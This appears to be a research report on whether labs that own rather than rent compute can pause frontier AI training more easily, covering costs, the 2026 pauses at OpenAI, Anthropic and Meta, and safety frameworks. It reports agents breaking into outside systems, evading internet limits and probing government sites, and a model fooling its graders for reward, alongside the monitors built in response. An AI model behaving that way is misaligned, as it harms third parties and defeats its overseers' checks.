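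OpenAI has less financial room for a pause. It told investors that it expects to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and to spend $278 billion more than it earns over the same period, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028. The forecast depends on revenue growing almost tenfold, to $350 billion in 2030, so the money could run out sooner if a pause slowed sales.

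OpenAI could respond by spending less. In early 2026 it cut its target for infrastructure spending by the end of the decade from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, Tangermann reported. Since the target fell that much in a few months, the original plans were probably not all binding contracts. An owner can also cancel future projects, but it can undo the purchase of a finished data centre only by selling it.

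### What investors can do about it

OpenAI's need for new money gives investors strong influence over it. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) reports that in October investors cut OpenAI's funding round by $10 billion and valued the company at $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion, and that OpenAI was still struggling to complete the round in early December. The piece is openly hostile to OpenAI, but it relies mostly on a Wall Street Journal report. A company struggling to raise money would have to explain a pause to the people deciding whether to fund it.

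Anthropic had already raised its money when it announced its delay, and its shares rose that day. This is weak evidence of how investors feel about pauses, because weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption may have pushed up the price. Investors would find it hard to overrule a pause. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts the founders' share of the votes on most matters at 50.1 percent, and as a public benefit corporation the company must weigh its stated mission against shareholders' returns. Shareholders who disliked a pause could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later.

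Neither protection depends on owning data centres. But it does matter whether an owner relies on debt. When investors grew nervous about AI spending in the autumn, they sold shares in debt-heavy cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius especially hard, according to Asianet Newsable. Those companies own a lot of chips but have little freedom to leave any idle.

### The price of lost time

A pause also delays the next model, and customers move quickly to whichever model they think is best. The Wall Street Journal compared business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic using data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the comparison, OpenAI's share rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent in the weeks after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter covers only part of the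 market, but few things other than a new model could change the split so quickly.

Suppose a lab earns $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in November, and a new model would raise that by 20 percent. Releasing it six weeks late costs about $1.2 billion in revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that margin, the delay costs about $760 million, more than two and a half times the $288 million the lab loses by idling 100,000 H100s. The two costs are equal if the model raises revenue by 7 or 8 percent.

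Over the six weeks themselves, lost sales don't always exceed the cost of idle machines. For lost sales to exceed that cost with 100,000 B200s, the model would have to raise revenue by about 25 percent. Lost sales can also be small. GPT-6.2, the follow-up to GPT-6, got a cool reception, and OpenAI's revenue didn't grow for two months, so releasing that model six weeks later might have cost OpenAI very little.

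Most of the value of being first comes after those six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called a delay of that length "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that was three months ahead would lose almost half its lead. It could also lose customers who build their products around a rival's model and don't want to switch back, and researchers who want to work on the best model.

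The effect on a company's value can be larger still. OpenAI's valuation fell by $150 billion after news that its annual revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion previously reported. A pause didn't cause the drop, and investors may have had other reasons for it, but it shows how much of a frontier lab's value depends on expected growth. The rent on 100,000 chips is tiny by comparison. If a lab believes that its models will soon do much of the work of building their successors, it will value a lead even more. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach that point.

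A lab can avoid much of the cost of idle machines by letting customers or safety researchers use them, but it can't avoid the lost time, which is the same whether it owns its chips or rents them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He doesn't put a figure on either, so neither can be compared with the company's compute bill. If labs mostly fear losing time, owning data centres removes only a small part of their reason not to pause.

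### Whether owners have spent too much to stop

Some might argue that owners are less able to pause than renters, because a company that has spent billions on data centres needs to earn the money back, while a renter can stop renting.

But most frontier labs that rent compute can't get out of their contracts. In the example, the owner paid $5.6 billion for its 100,000 chips, while a renter with a three-year take-or-pay contract at $2.95 per chip-hour would owe more, about $7.8 billion. Pausing wouldn't cancel either cost, but the owner can recover part of its money by selling the chips, which hold their value well when rents are high. A renter can usually transfer its lease only if the landlord agrees.

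People don't always ignore sunk costs. Executives who have argued for a huge data centre may feel they have to justify it, and investors may expect them to. Renters face this pressure too. OpenAI owned no data centres outright in March, when, as Tangermann reported, an analyst at the research firm Futurum told CNBC that the market wanted the company's revenue to grow fast enough to justify its spending.

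The objection is a stronger argument against leaving machines idle than against pausing training. An owner with loans to repay, or with executives who want a return, will not want its machines to earn nothing, but it can earn money without training frontier models by serving customers or leasing the machines out. SpaceX earned far more from its chips after it began renting them to Anthropic than it had from using them for Grok. Owners' spending therefore pushes them to keep their chips in use but doesn't force them to keep training, and the customer that pays the most may be a rival lab.

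## What labs did with their compute in the pauses of 2026

At least three frontier labs held back some of their work for safety reasons in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, stopped or postponed training, while Meta, which runs its own data centres, postponed the launch of a model. So the year produced several pauses by renters, whose chips should end up with rivals if the argument for owning compute is right, but no example of an owner leaving a training cluster idle.

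No public account describes that. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully disclosed how it used its chips instead, and most of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements about which work stopped and which continued.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI first stopped inference rather than training. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a safer way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

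OpenAI also stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During the same period it was testing Astra, which it launched in September as GPT-6. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August and described it in the past tense, so it was probably already over.

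The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date it restarted. If the hold began soon after the July incident, it lasted about five or six weeks, but OpenAI hasn't published the starting date. It is also unclear whether the run was under way before the hold, because OpenAI first called it "planned" and later wrote that it had "restarted" it. Stopping a run partway frees its chips at once, but if this run had not begun, the chips may have been in use for other work or held in reserve.

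During its pause, OpenAI still ran smaller training jobs and evaluations, partly to test its new safeguards. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured environments first, and many other jobs involving Astra had to wait for engineers to move them. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work: "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

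Safety researchers therefore had priority, but they didn't necessarily have more compute than before. OpenAI hasn't said how many chips each group got, or whether safety teams received any from the paused runs. Those chips could easily have gone to serving customers instead, since RL hardware can usually do that too.

Some compute went to monitoring. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and of all inference in which Astra uses tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the monitored inference, so the $517 million a year calculated earlier for 100,000 H100s is right only if all of those chips run monitored inference. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers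 for the monitoring and hasn't said what share of its compute it monitors.

Monitoring couldn't have used all the chips freed by pausing a very large training run. At 20 percent of the compute used for the inference it covers, monitoring would need 100,000 chips only if it covered inference on 500,000 others.

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not including the pause itself. If 100,000 H100s had stood idle for two weeks, the lost rent would have been about $99 million at November's price, but some were probably in use, given how much other work continued.

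The pause may have hurt OpenAI more by delaying future models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI had planned to release the later models, so they can't measure the delay.

### OpenAI's wider halt in September

OpenAI paused work again three weeks after the large run restarted. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The pause reportedly lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

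It is unclear exactly what OpenAI stopped. Its announcement listed "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use". If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, pretraining, which doesn't involve tools, could have continued. The press took the announcement to mean that OpenAI had paused all training of its latest models.

The September halt covered training and some of OpenAI's own use of its best models. This probably made it stricter than the August pause, when OpenAI had already reopened some of that work. But it applied only to the most capable models, so researchers could presumably keep using older ones on the same chips.

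OpenAI hasn't published how it used the machines during the 11-day halt or what the halt cost. Renting them out in that time would have been hard. Anthropic needed more than twice as long to move into Colossus 1, and OpenAI intended to resume once it had confidence in its additional safeguards.

### Anthropic's RL environments

Anthropic made several changes to its training in 2026 and described many of them only months later. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, covers the period from February. That month the company discarded three days of RL training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun to collect rewards by fooling its graders. It then resumed training from a version saved before the problem appeared. This is a rare case of a lab reporting how much training time it gave up for safety.

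In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. Models can continue to train in working environments during such a freeze, so the freeze alone doesn't leave a cluster idle.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining or RL to work on security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these moves together with the pauses that followed the summer's incidents. But Anthropic says the effort began in early April, before those incidents, and that most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by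 early summer.

The summer pause came after Anthropic found that its models had got into outside computer systems during tests. The company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. By 31 August most RL training had resumed. Some environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending an improved detection system.

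A pause of this kind may have freed very little compute. A single RL run can draw on many environments, so if a lab removes the riskiest ones, the model can continue training in the rest on the same chips. The model would then get less practice at certain tasks. Anthropic hasn't said how many environments it paused, how much of its training they accounted for or whether any run stopped completely.

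Anthropic's public position at the time makes the size of its pause harder to judge. In mid-August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. By then it had probably paused some of the RL environments, but it had not yet disclosed this. The pause would be consistent with its public position if those environments were a small part of training.

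### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

Anthropic's autumn delay comes closest to the pause described in the argument, because it affected pretraining. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a follow-up to his September call for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He also wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

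Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic seems to have postponed the start of a run rather than halted one, despite the headline. In October, the chips it had set aside must have been in use for something else or still arriving from suppliers. Anthropic hasn't said how it used them in November and December.

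A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the compute for post-training, the later stage that includes RL, as it would have done anyway. There is some circumstantial support for this, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, so it had new models to serve and probably others still in development. If the chips moved from one stage to the next on schedule, the delay might have left few of them idle.

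Anthropic continued its research during the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research would make up for some but not all of the delay. Anthropic may wait longer than six weeks if its security isn't good enough by January, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

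Anthropic has been more open about staff than about chips. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In November it was moving another 100 or more people, including some senior technical leaders. It also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

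A lab with fewer people on capability research has less use for freed chips there, unless its models can take over the work. Tech Trenches notes that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. It also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent several weeks inside Anthropic and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with around 80 percent of the speed-up probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimates ranged from 1.3 to three times as fast, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the finding is roughly right, Anthropic kept one of its main sources of progress running throughout the delay.

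### How much the delay slowed Anthropic

The best available estimate is that a six-week pretraining delay, during which other research continues, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. It comes from modelling by the AI Futures Project, reported in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so it has reason to stress how little the delay achieves, but no competing estimate seems to exist.

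Anthropic can also make up part of the delay because its compute keeps growing, with the last of its SpaceX capacity due in December. At the growth rates from Epoch AI (2.5-fold a year) and Gan (fourfold), it would start the run with 11 to 17 percent more compute than six weeks earlier. If all the added compute could join the run and speed it up in proportion, a 12-week run would finish one to two weeks sooner, leaving about four or five weeks of the delay.

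In the same essay, Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

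This rule would free almost no compute, because researchers could run the previous model on the same chips while they waited. By Lifland's estimates, it would still delay AI progress several times as much as postponing the pretraining run, at least if Anthropic kept to it for years. The comparison is a bit unfair, since that run is postponed only once and the rule applies to every new frontier model. But the size of the effect doesn't depend on who owns the chips.

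### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic hasn't published a figure for the delay. Its rent is a sunk cost. If its $70.7 billion of commitments for the year after September fall due evenly, it owes about $8 billion over any six weeks.

Lost sales are harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year. If the next model would raise that by 20 percent, which is again a guess, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.5 billion in sales, or about $1 billion in profit at the margin used earlier. NDTV reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, but companies routinely give investors this kind of warning.

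Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's announcement, according to Tech Trenches, which concludes that the market didn't see the six-week delay as a cost. The rumours about an encryption breakthrough were one reason for the price to rise that day. Another was that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy them. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay, so investors could already take it into account when the shares began trading on 19 November.

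Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is only partly convinced by Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often made such sacrifices for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a near-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by outside pressure.

### Meta's delayed launch

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed the launch of one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta is the only one of the three labs that owns its data centres, but delaying a launch doesn't stop training, so this case doesn't show whether ownership makes a training pause more effective.

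It is unclear how long Meta waited, what it did with the chips that would have served the model, and what the delay cost. There is no evidence that its decision not to lease capacity to Anthropic was related to Muse.

A lab that rents its compute can delay a launch as easily as one that owns it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay lasted longer than any of the year's training pauses, and Anthropic could use its compute for other work throughout.

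### The cases compared

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued | Known use of the compute | Cost | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and products | Safety work moved to secured systems first; monitoring added about 20 percent to the inference it covered | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | OpenAI; Forlini |
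| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | The whole run | Until 28 August; starting date not public | Smaller training runs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Work on the most capable models, at least where it used tools | 20 September to 1 October, reportedly | Presumably work with older models | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Press Trust of India; Associated Press |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; longer for some | Probably RL training in other environments | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
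| Anthropic, autumn | The start of pretraining for the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research; serving customers | Not disclosed | No figure | StanislavKrym; UA.News |
| Meta | The launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Probably training | Unclear | Unclear | ETV Bharat |

### Why the chips probably stayed with their tenants

Self-interest was reason enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their chips from rivals, since both wanted to use the machines again within weeks. If Anthropic had released a pretraining cluster in mid-November, a new tenant might have finished setting up around mid-December, only weeks before Anthropic planned to start its own run. In a shortage, Anthropic might not have found another cluster of that size.

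Anthropic could also earn more from its own customers than from a subtenant, so it would have had good reason not to sublease even if it didn't care about slowing its rivals.

During the delay, SemiAnalysis published an unconfirmed report that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. If Anthropic does return them, it will more likely be because it has better chips than because it paused. The H200s are older chips, and new tenants could move in only from early 2027, around the time Anthropic planned to begin pretraining.

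World Journal reports that Anthropic recently took on more of SpaceX's surplus compute. If that is right, the lab that was pausing gained compute from a rival, which is the opposite of what the argument implies. Anthropic may just have been preparing for January.

The cases are much weaker evidence about pauses long enough for many leases to expire. They also don't show what a renter would do if it ran short of money, because Anthropic had recently raised $81 billion and OpenAI stopped only part of its work for a few weeks.

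### What the labs have not disclosed

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how many chips any of its pauses freed, so outsiders cannot calculate how much frontier training the pauses prevented. A two-week halt on 5,000 chips and one on 100,000 would both fit OpenAI's description.

They also haven't said how the freed compute was divided among customers, safety research, other training and their own staff's use of models. The last share matters most, because if Anthropic gave the chips it had set aside for pretraining to copies of Claude working on capability research, the delay could have sped up some of that research.

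Anthropic's accounts may eventually help show whether chips meant for pretraining went to serving customers instead. Serving customers made up at most 27 percent of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. If that share jumps in the last quarter, some of those chips probably did go to customers, although the models Anthropic released in November could also have raised the share.

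## Promises to pause in company safety frameworks

In most of the pauses of 2026, a lab decided at the time what to stop and for how long. A lab can also promise in advance to stop. After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that match dangerous model abilities to required safeguards (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If owning compute made a pause easier, one might expect owners to promise more in these documents than renters do.

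Companies usually promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company must delay releasing the model, training a stronger one, or both. For example, the threshold might be the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. The safeguards might be filters that block such requests and enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights.

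Vague wording about the threshold, the safeguards or the pause itself can weaken a promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts to bypass a filter that may succeed. Many companies write that they "may" pause, which leaves the decision open even if the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are missing.

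Halting releases frees almost no training chips, so ownership of the data centre matters mainly when a lab has promised to stop development.

### Anthropic's pledge and its rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the clause requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

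Anthropic's policy still allowed an exception. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in version 2.2 that applies if a competitor develops dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

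In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

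Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which PC Gamer reported as the end of the pause commitment, but it put narrower ones in an appendix about competitors. That appendix was already in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The table gives the terms in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
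|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protection against risk, and to delay development and release until it can |
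| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" refers only to automating research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress accelerates, probably because AI is doing the research, to at least twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. If effective training compute grew 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate, the progress of two normal years.

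A speed-up that comes from buying more chips doesn't count toward the threshold. In July, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI.

Anthropic's promise to delay now covers one of the four dangers in its policy. For models that could help make biological weapons, the company promises to maintain certain protections but doesn't promise to stop training if they fail. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out. It added a similar clarification in April because readers found the earlier wording unclear (Anthropic, 2026).

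The threshold may be close. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which seems to come near the definition, but METR looked only at well-specified tasks and its estimates varied widely.

Even if Anthropic crossed the threshold, the appendix might not require it to delay. If Anthropic and one competitor both had highly capable models and the competitor's safeguards were weak, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead and its competitors wouldn't all be safe. This is probably the most likely situation, since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

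Anthropic's policy also requires a delay only if the company has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Labs keep unreleased models secret, so Anthropic would often be unsure, and the policy leaves such cases to its best judgement. A firmer version would require a delay unless Anthropic had strong evidence that a competitor was about to overtake it.

### How a lead limits the delay

A leading lab's promise to pause applies only while its lead is significant. If Anthropic were three months ahead, its competitors kept their pace, and it considered one month the smallest significant lead, it could pause for about two months. After that it could resume, even if it had not contained the risk.

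This period can be much shorter if the freed chips go to rivals. In the earlier example of a renter that gives up its machines, a single rival got a head start of about eight weeks by receiving all the leaked capacity. That would cut Anthropic's lead from 13 weeks to five, and the lead would fall below a month after about a week of waiting. A lab that keeps its chips away from rivals can therefore stay bound by its promise for longer.

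Anthropic's safety policy has no rule on what happens to compute during a delay. Under the policy, Anthropic could sublease the chips to a competitor if its contracts allowed that.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must review major contracts for consistency with it. This review could cover whether a landlord may resell machines during a pause, though the policy's only example is a deployment partnership.

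Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, they need the approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. This is a useful check, because any lab that wants to continue can argue that others would be just as dangerous. But the board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

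### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model still in development reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards for the development work, whether or not it plans to release the model. Only the Critical threshold could free training compute. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at Critical, but note that the framework has no rule on withdrawing a model already in use.

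In 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting without proof that the model had crossed the line is stricter than Anthropic's requirement of clear or strong evidence about its competitors. But the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so it's hard to tell how much of the summer's slowdown came from the promise.

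The break-in also exposed a gap in the framework. Until Astra, OpenAI had assessed its models at High rather than Critical, so the rule on development had not applied to them. Another unreleased model nevertheless carried out the break-in. A halt that depends on a capability threshold does not cover a model that behaves badly below it.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wanted the new version to cover training as well as deployment, but gave no date for it. Some of the stricter rules on monitoring and secure environments were already in force by the time of the announcement. The announcement included a new rule on pausing after an unresolved monitoring alert, but that rule applies to the suspicious activity, not to a model's whole development.

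OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. A board committee can review their decisions and, according to Stelling and colleagues, the full board can reverse them.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's promise. Stelling and colleagues found a clause that lets OpenAI judge whether its safeguards are adequate by comparing them with other developers' practices. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows it to lower its standard towards a less careful rival's only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's.

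### What twelve companies promised

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, which had previously rated AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. Two researchers scored the twelve frameworks between them, and two more checked the scores for consistency. A score of 0 percent meant the company didn't mention the subject, 50 percent meant it covered the subject moderately well but left important gaps, and 100 percent meant its policy was exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

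The overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. One criterion was having a clear policy to put development on hold if the company can't achieve the required safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on it, at 50 percent, and the other eight companies scored 25 or lower.

These scores cover what companies published in 2025, so Anthropic's 50 percent is for version 2.2, before the rewrite. That version earned the score by promising to pause the training of more capable models. The study did not check whether companies kept their promises, and it notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its evaluation results. It also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third overall.

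Four companies can have the same score for very different promises. Meta clearly commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor has already released a model with the same ability, the promise doesn't apply. So Meta would have to stop mainly when it was in the lead, much like Anthropic under the first of its promises.

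xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It's surprising that this earned the same score as OpenAI's promise to halt further development. A company that "may" shut down a system keeps its promise whatever it does, although xAI does at least contemplate a complete shutdown.

xAI's framework also became looser over time. A draft from February 2025 included specific capability thresholds, which the final version in August left out. In between, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft thresholds for hacking. The company might have had good reasons for removing them, but it didn't publish any.

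Google DeepMind made similar changes to its framework. The second version set the threshold for automating AI research at a substantial speed-up, such as doubling the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. The third version uses unspecified "historical rates" as the baseline. It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Google DeepMind scored 25 percent or lower for a halt policy.

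Microsoft and Amazon also scored no higher than 25 percent, which on the study's scale means that a company addresses a subject partly and with little detail. Both scored much higher for their measures to protect models from theft. Amazon scored 74 percent, the best of all twelve companies, and Microsoft scored 49 percent. Both run large cloud businesses, so they have a lot of experience in keeping data centres secure.

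### Whether owners promise more

The table below compares the seven companies. The Anthropic row describes the current policy. The other entries are based on the 2025 frameworks, except for whether the two companies own or rent their compute.

| Company | Compute | Promise to halt | Effect of competitors' conduct | Who decides | Halt score, 2025 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Renter | Halts development at Critical; withholds release at High | May adjust its safeguards, within limits | Company leaders; the board can reverse their decisions | 50% | OpenAI; Stelling |
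| Anthropic | Renter | Delays development and release of highly capable models in two situations | Decides whether the promise applies at all | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust too | 50%, for the older version | Anthropic; Stelling |
| Meta | Owner | Stops development if safeguards fail | No halt if the model adds no unique danger | Probably company leaders | 50% | Stelling |
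| xAI | Owner | "May" temporarily shut a system down | No clause quoted in the study | Unclear | 50% | Stelling |
| Google DeepMind | Lab inside an owner | Weak or partial at best | Can justify a release by comparison with competitors' models | An unnamed "governance function" | 25% or lower | Stelling |
| Microsoft | Owner | Weak or partial at best | No clause quoted in the study | Unclear | 25% or lower | Stelling |
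| Amazon | Owner | Weak or partial at best | No clause quoted in the study | Probably senior leaders, who receive the test results | 25% or lower | Stelling |

Companies that own their data centres didn't make firmer promises to pause than companies that rent. The two renters each scored 50 percent, while the five owners averaged 35 percent at most. Seven companies are too few to show that renting leads to better promises, and Microsoft and Amazon were not among the leading model developers when the researchers scored them. Without those two, the only difference between owners and renters is Google DeepMind's low score.

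Owning compute doesn't seem to predict better security either. Amazon and Microsoft had the highest security scores among these seven companies, but two other owners, Meta and xAI, scored 10 percent and zero, well below the two renters' 40 percent.

Ownership of compute makes little difference in the frameworks because companies wrote them to manage dangerous models, and a threshold for biological weapons is the same whoever owns the chips. None of the halt clauses quoted in the study mentions compute. A company could therefore keep its promise to stop training and still lease the freed cluster to a rival.

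A company that wanted its framework to deal with leakage could add a short clause promising not to lease, sublease or release the affected machines to another frontier developer during a halt, and to publish what the machines are used for instead. An owner could make that promise on its own for machines it hasn't yet leased out. A renter could make it only for as long as its contracts last, and only if its landlords couldn't take the machines back early. Owners could therefore make this promise more firmly than renters, but none of the quoted clauses includes it.

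A company's safety framework may also not cover the chips it rents to other labs. Amazon's test results go to the head of its own model development team, which suggests that its framework is about Amazon's models. A halt under it would therefore probably not affect the chips that Amazon rents to Anthropic. Similarly, a halt at Google DeepMind would probably not affect the chips that Google rents out.

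### Pausing if others do

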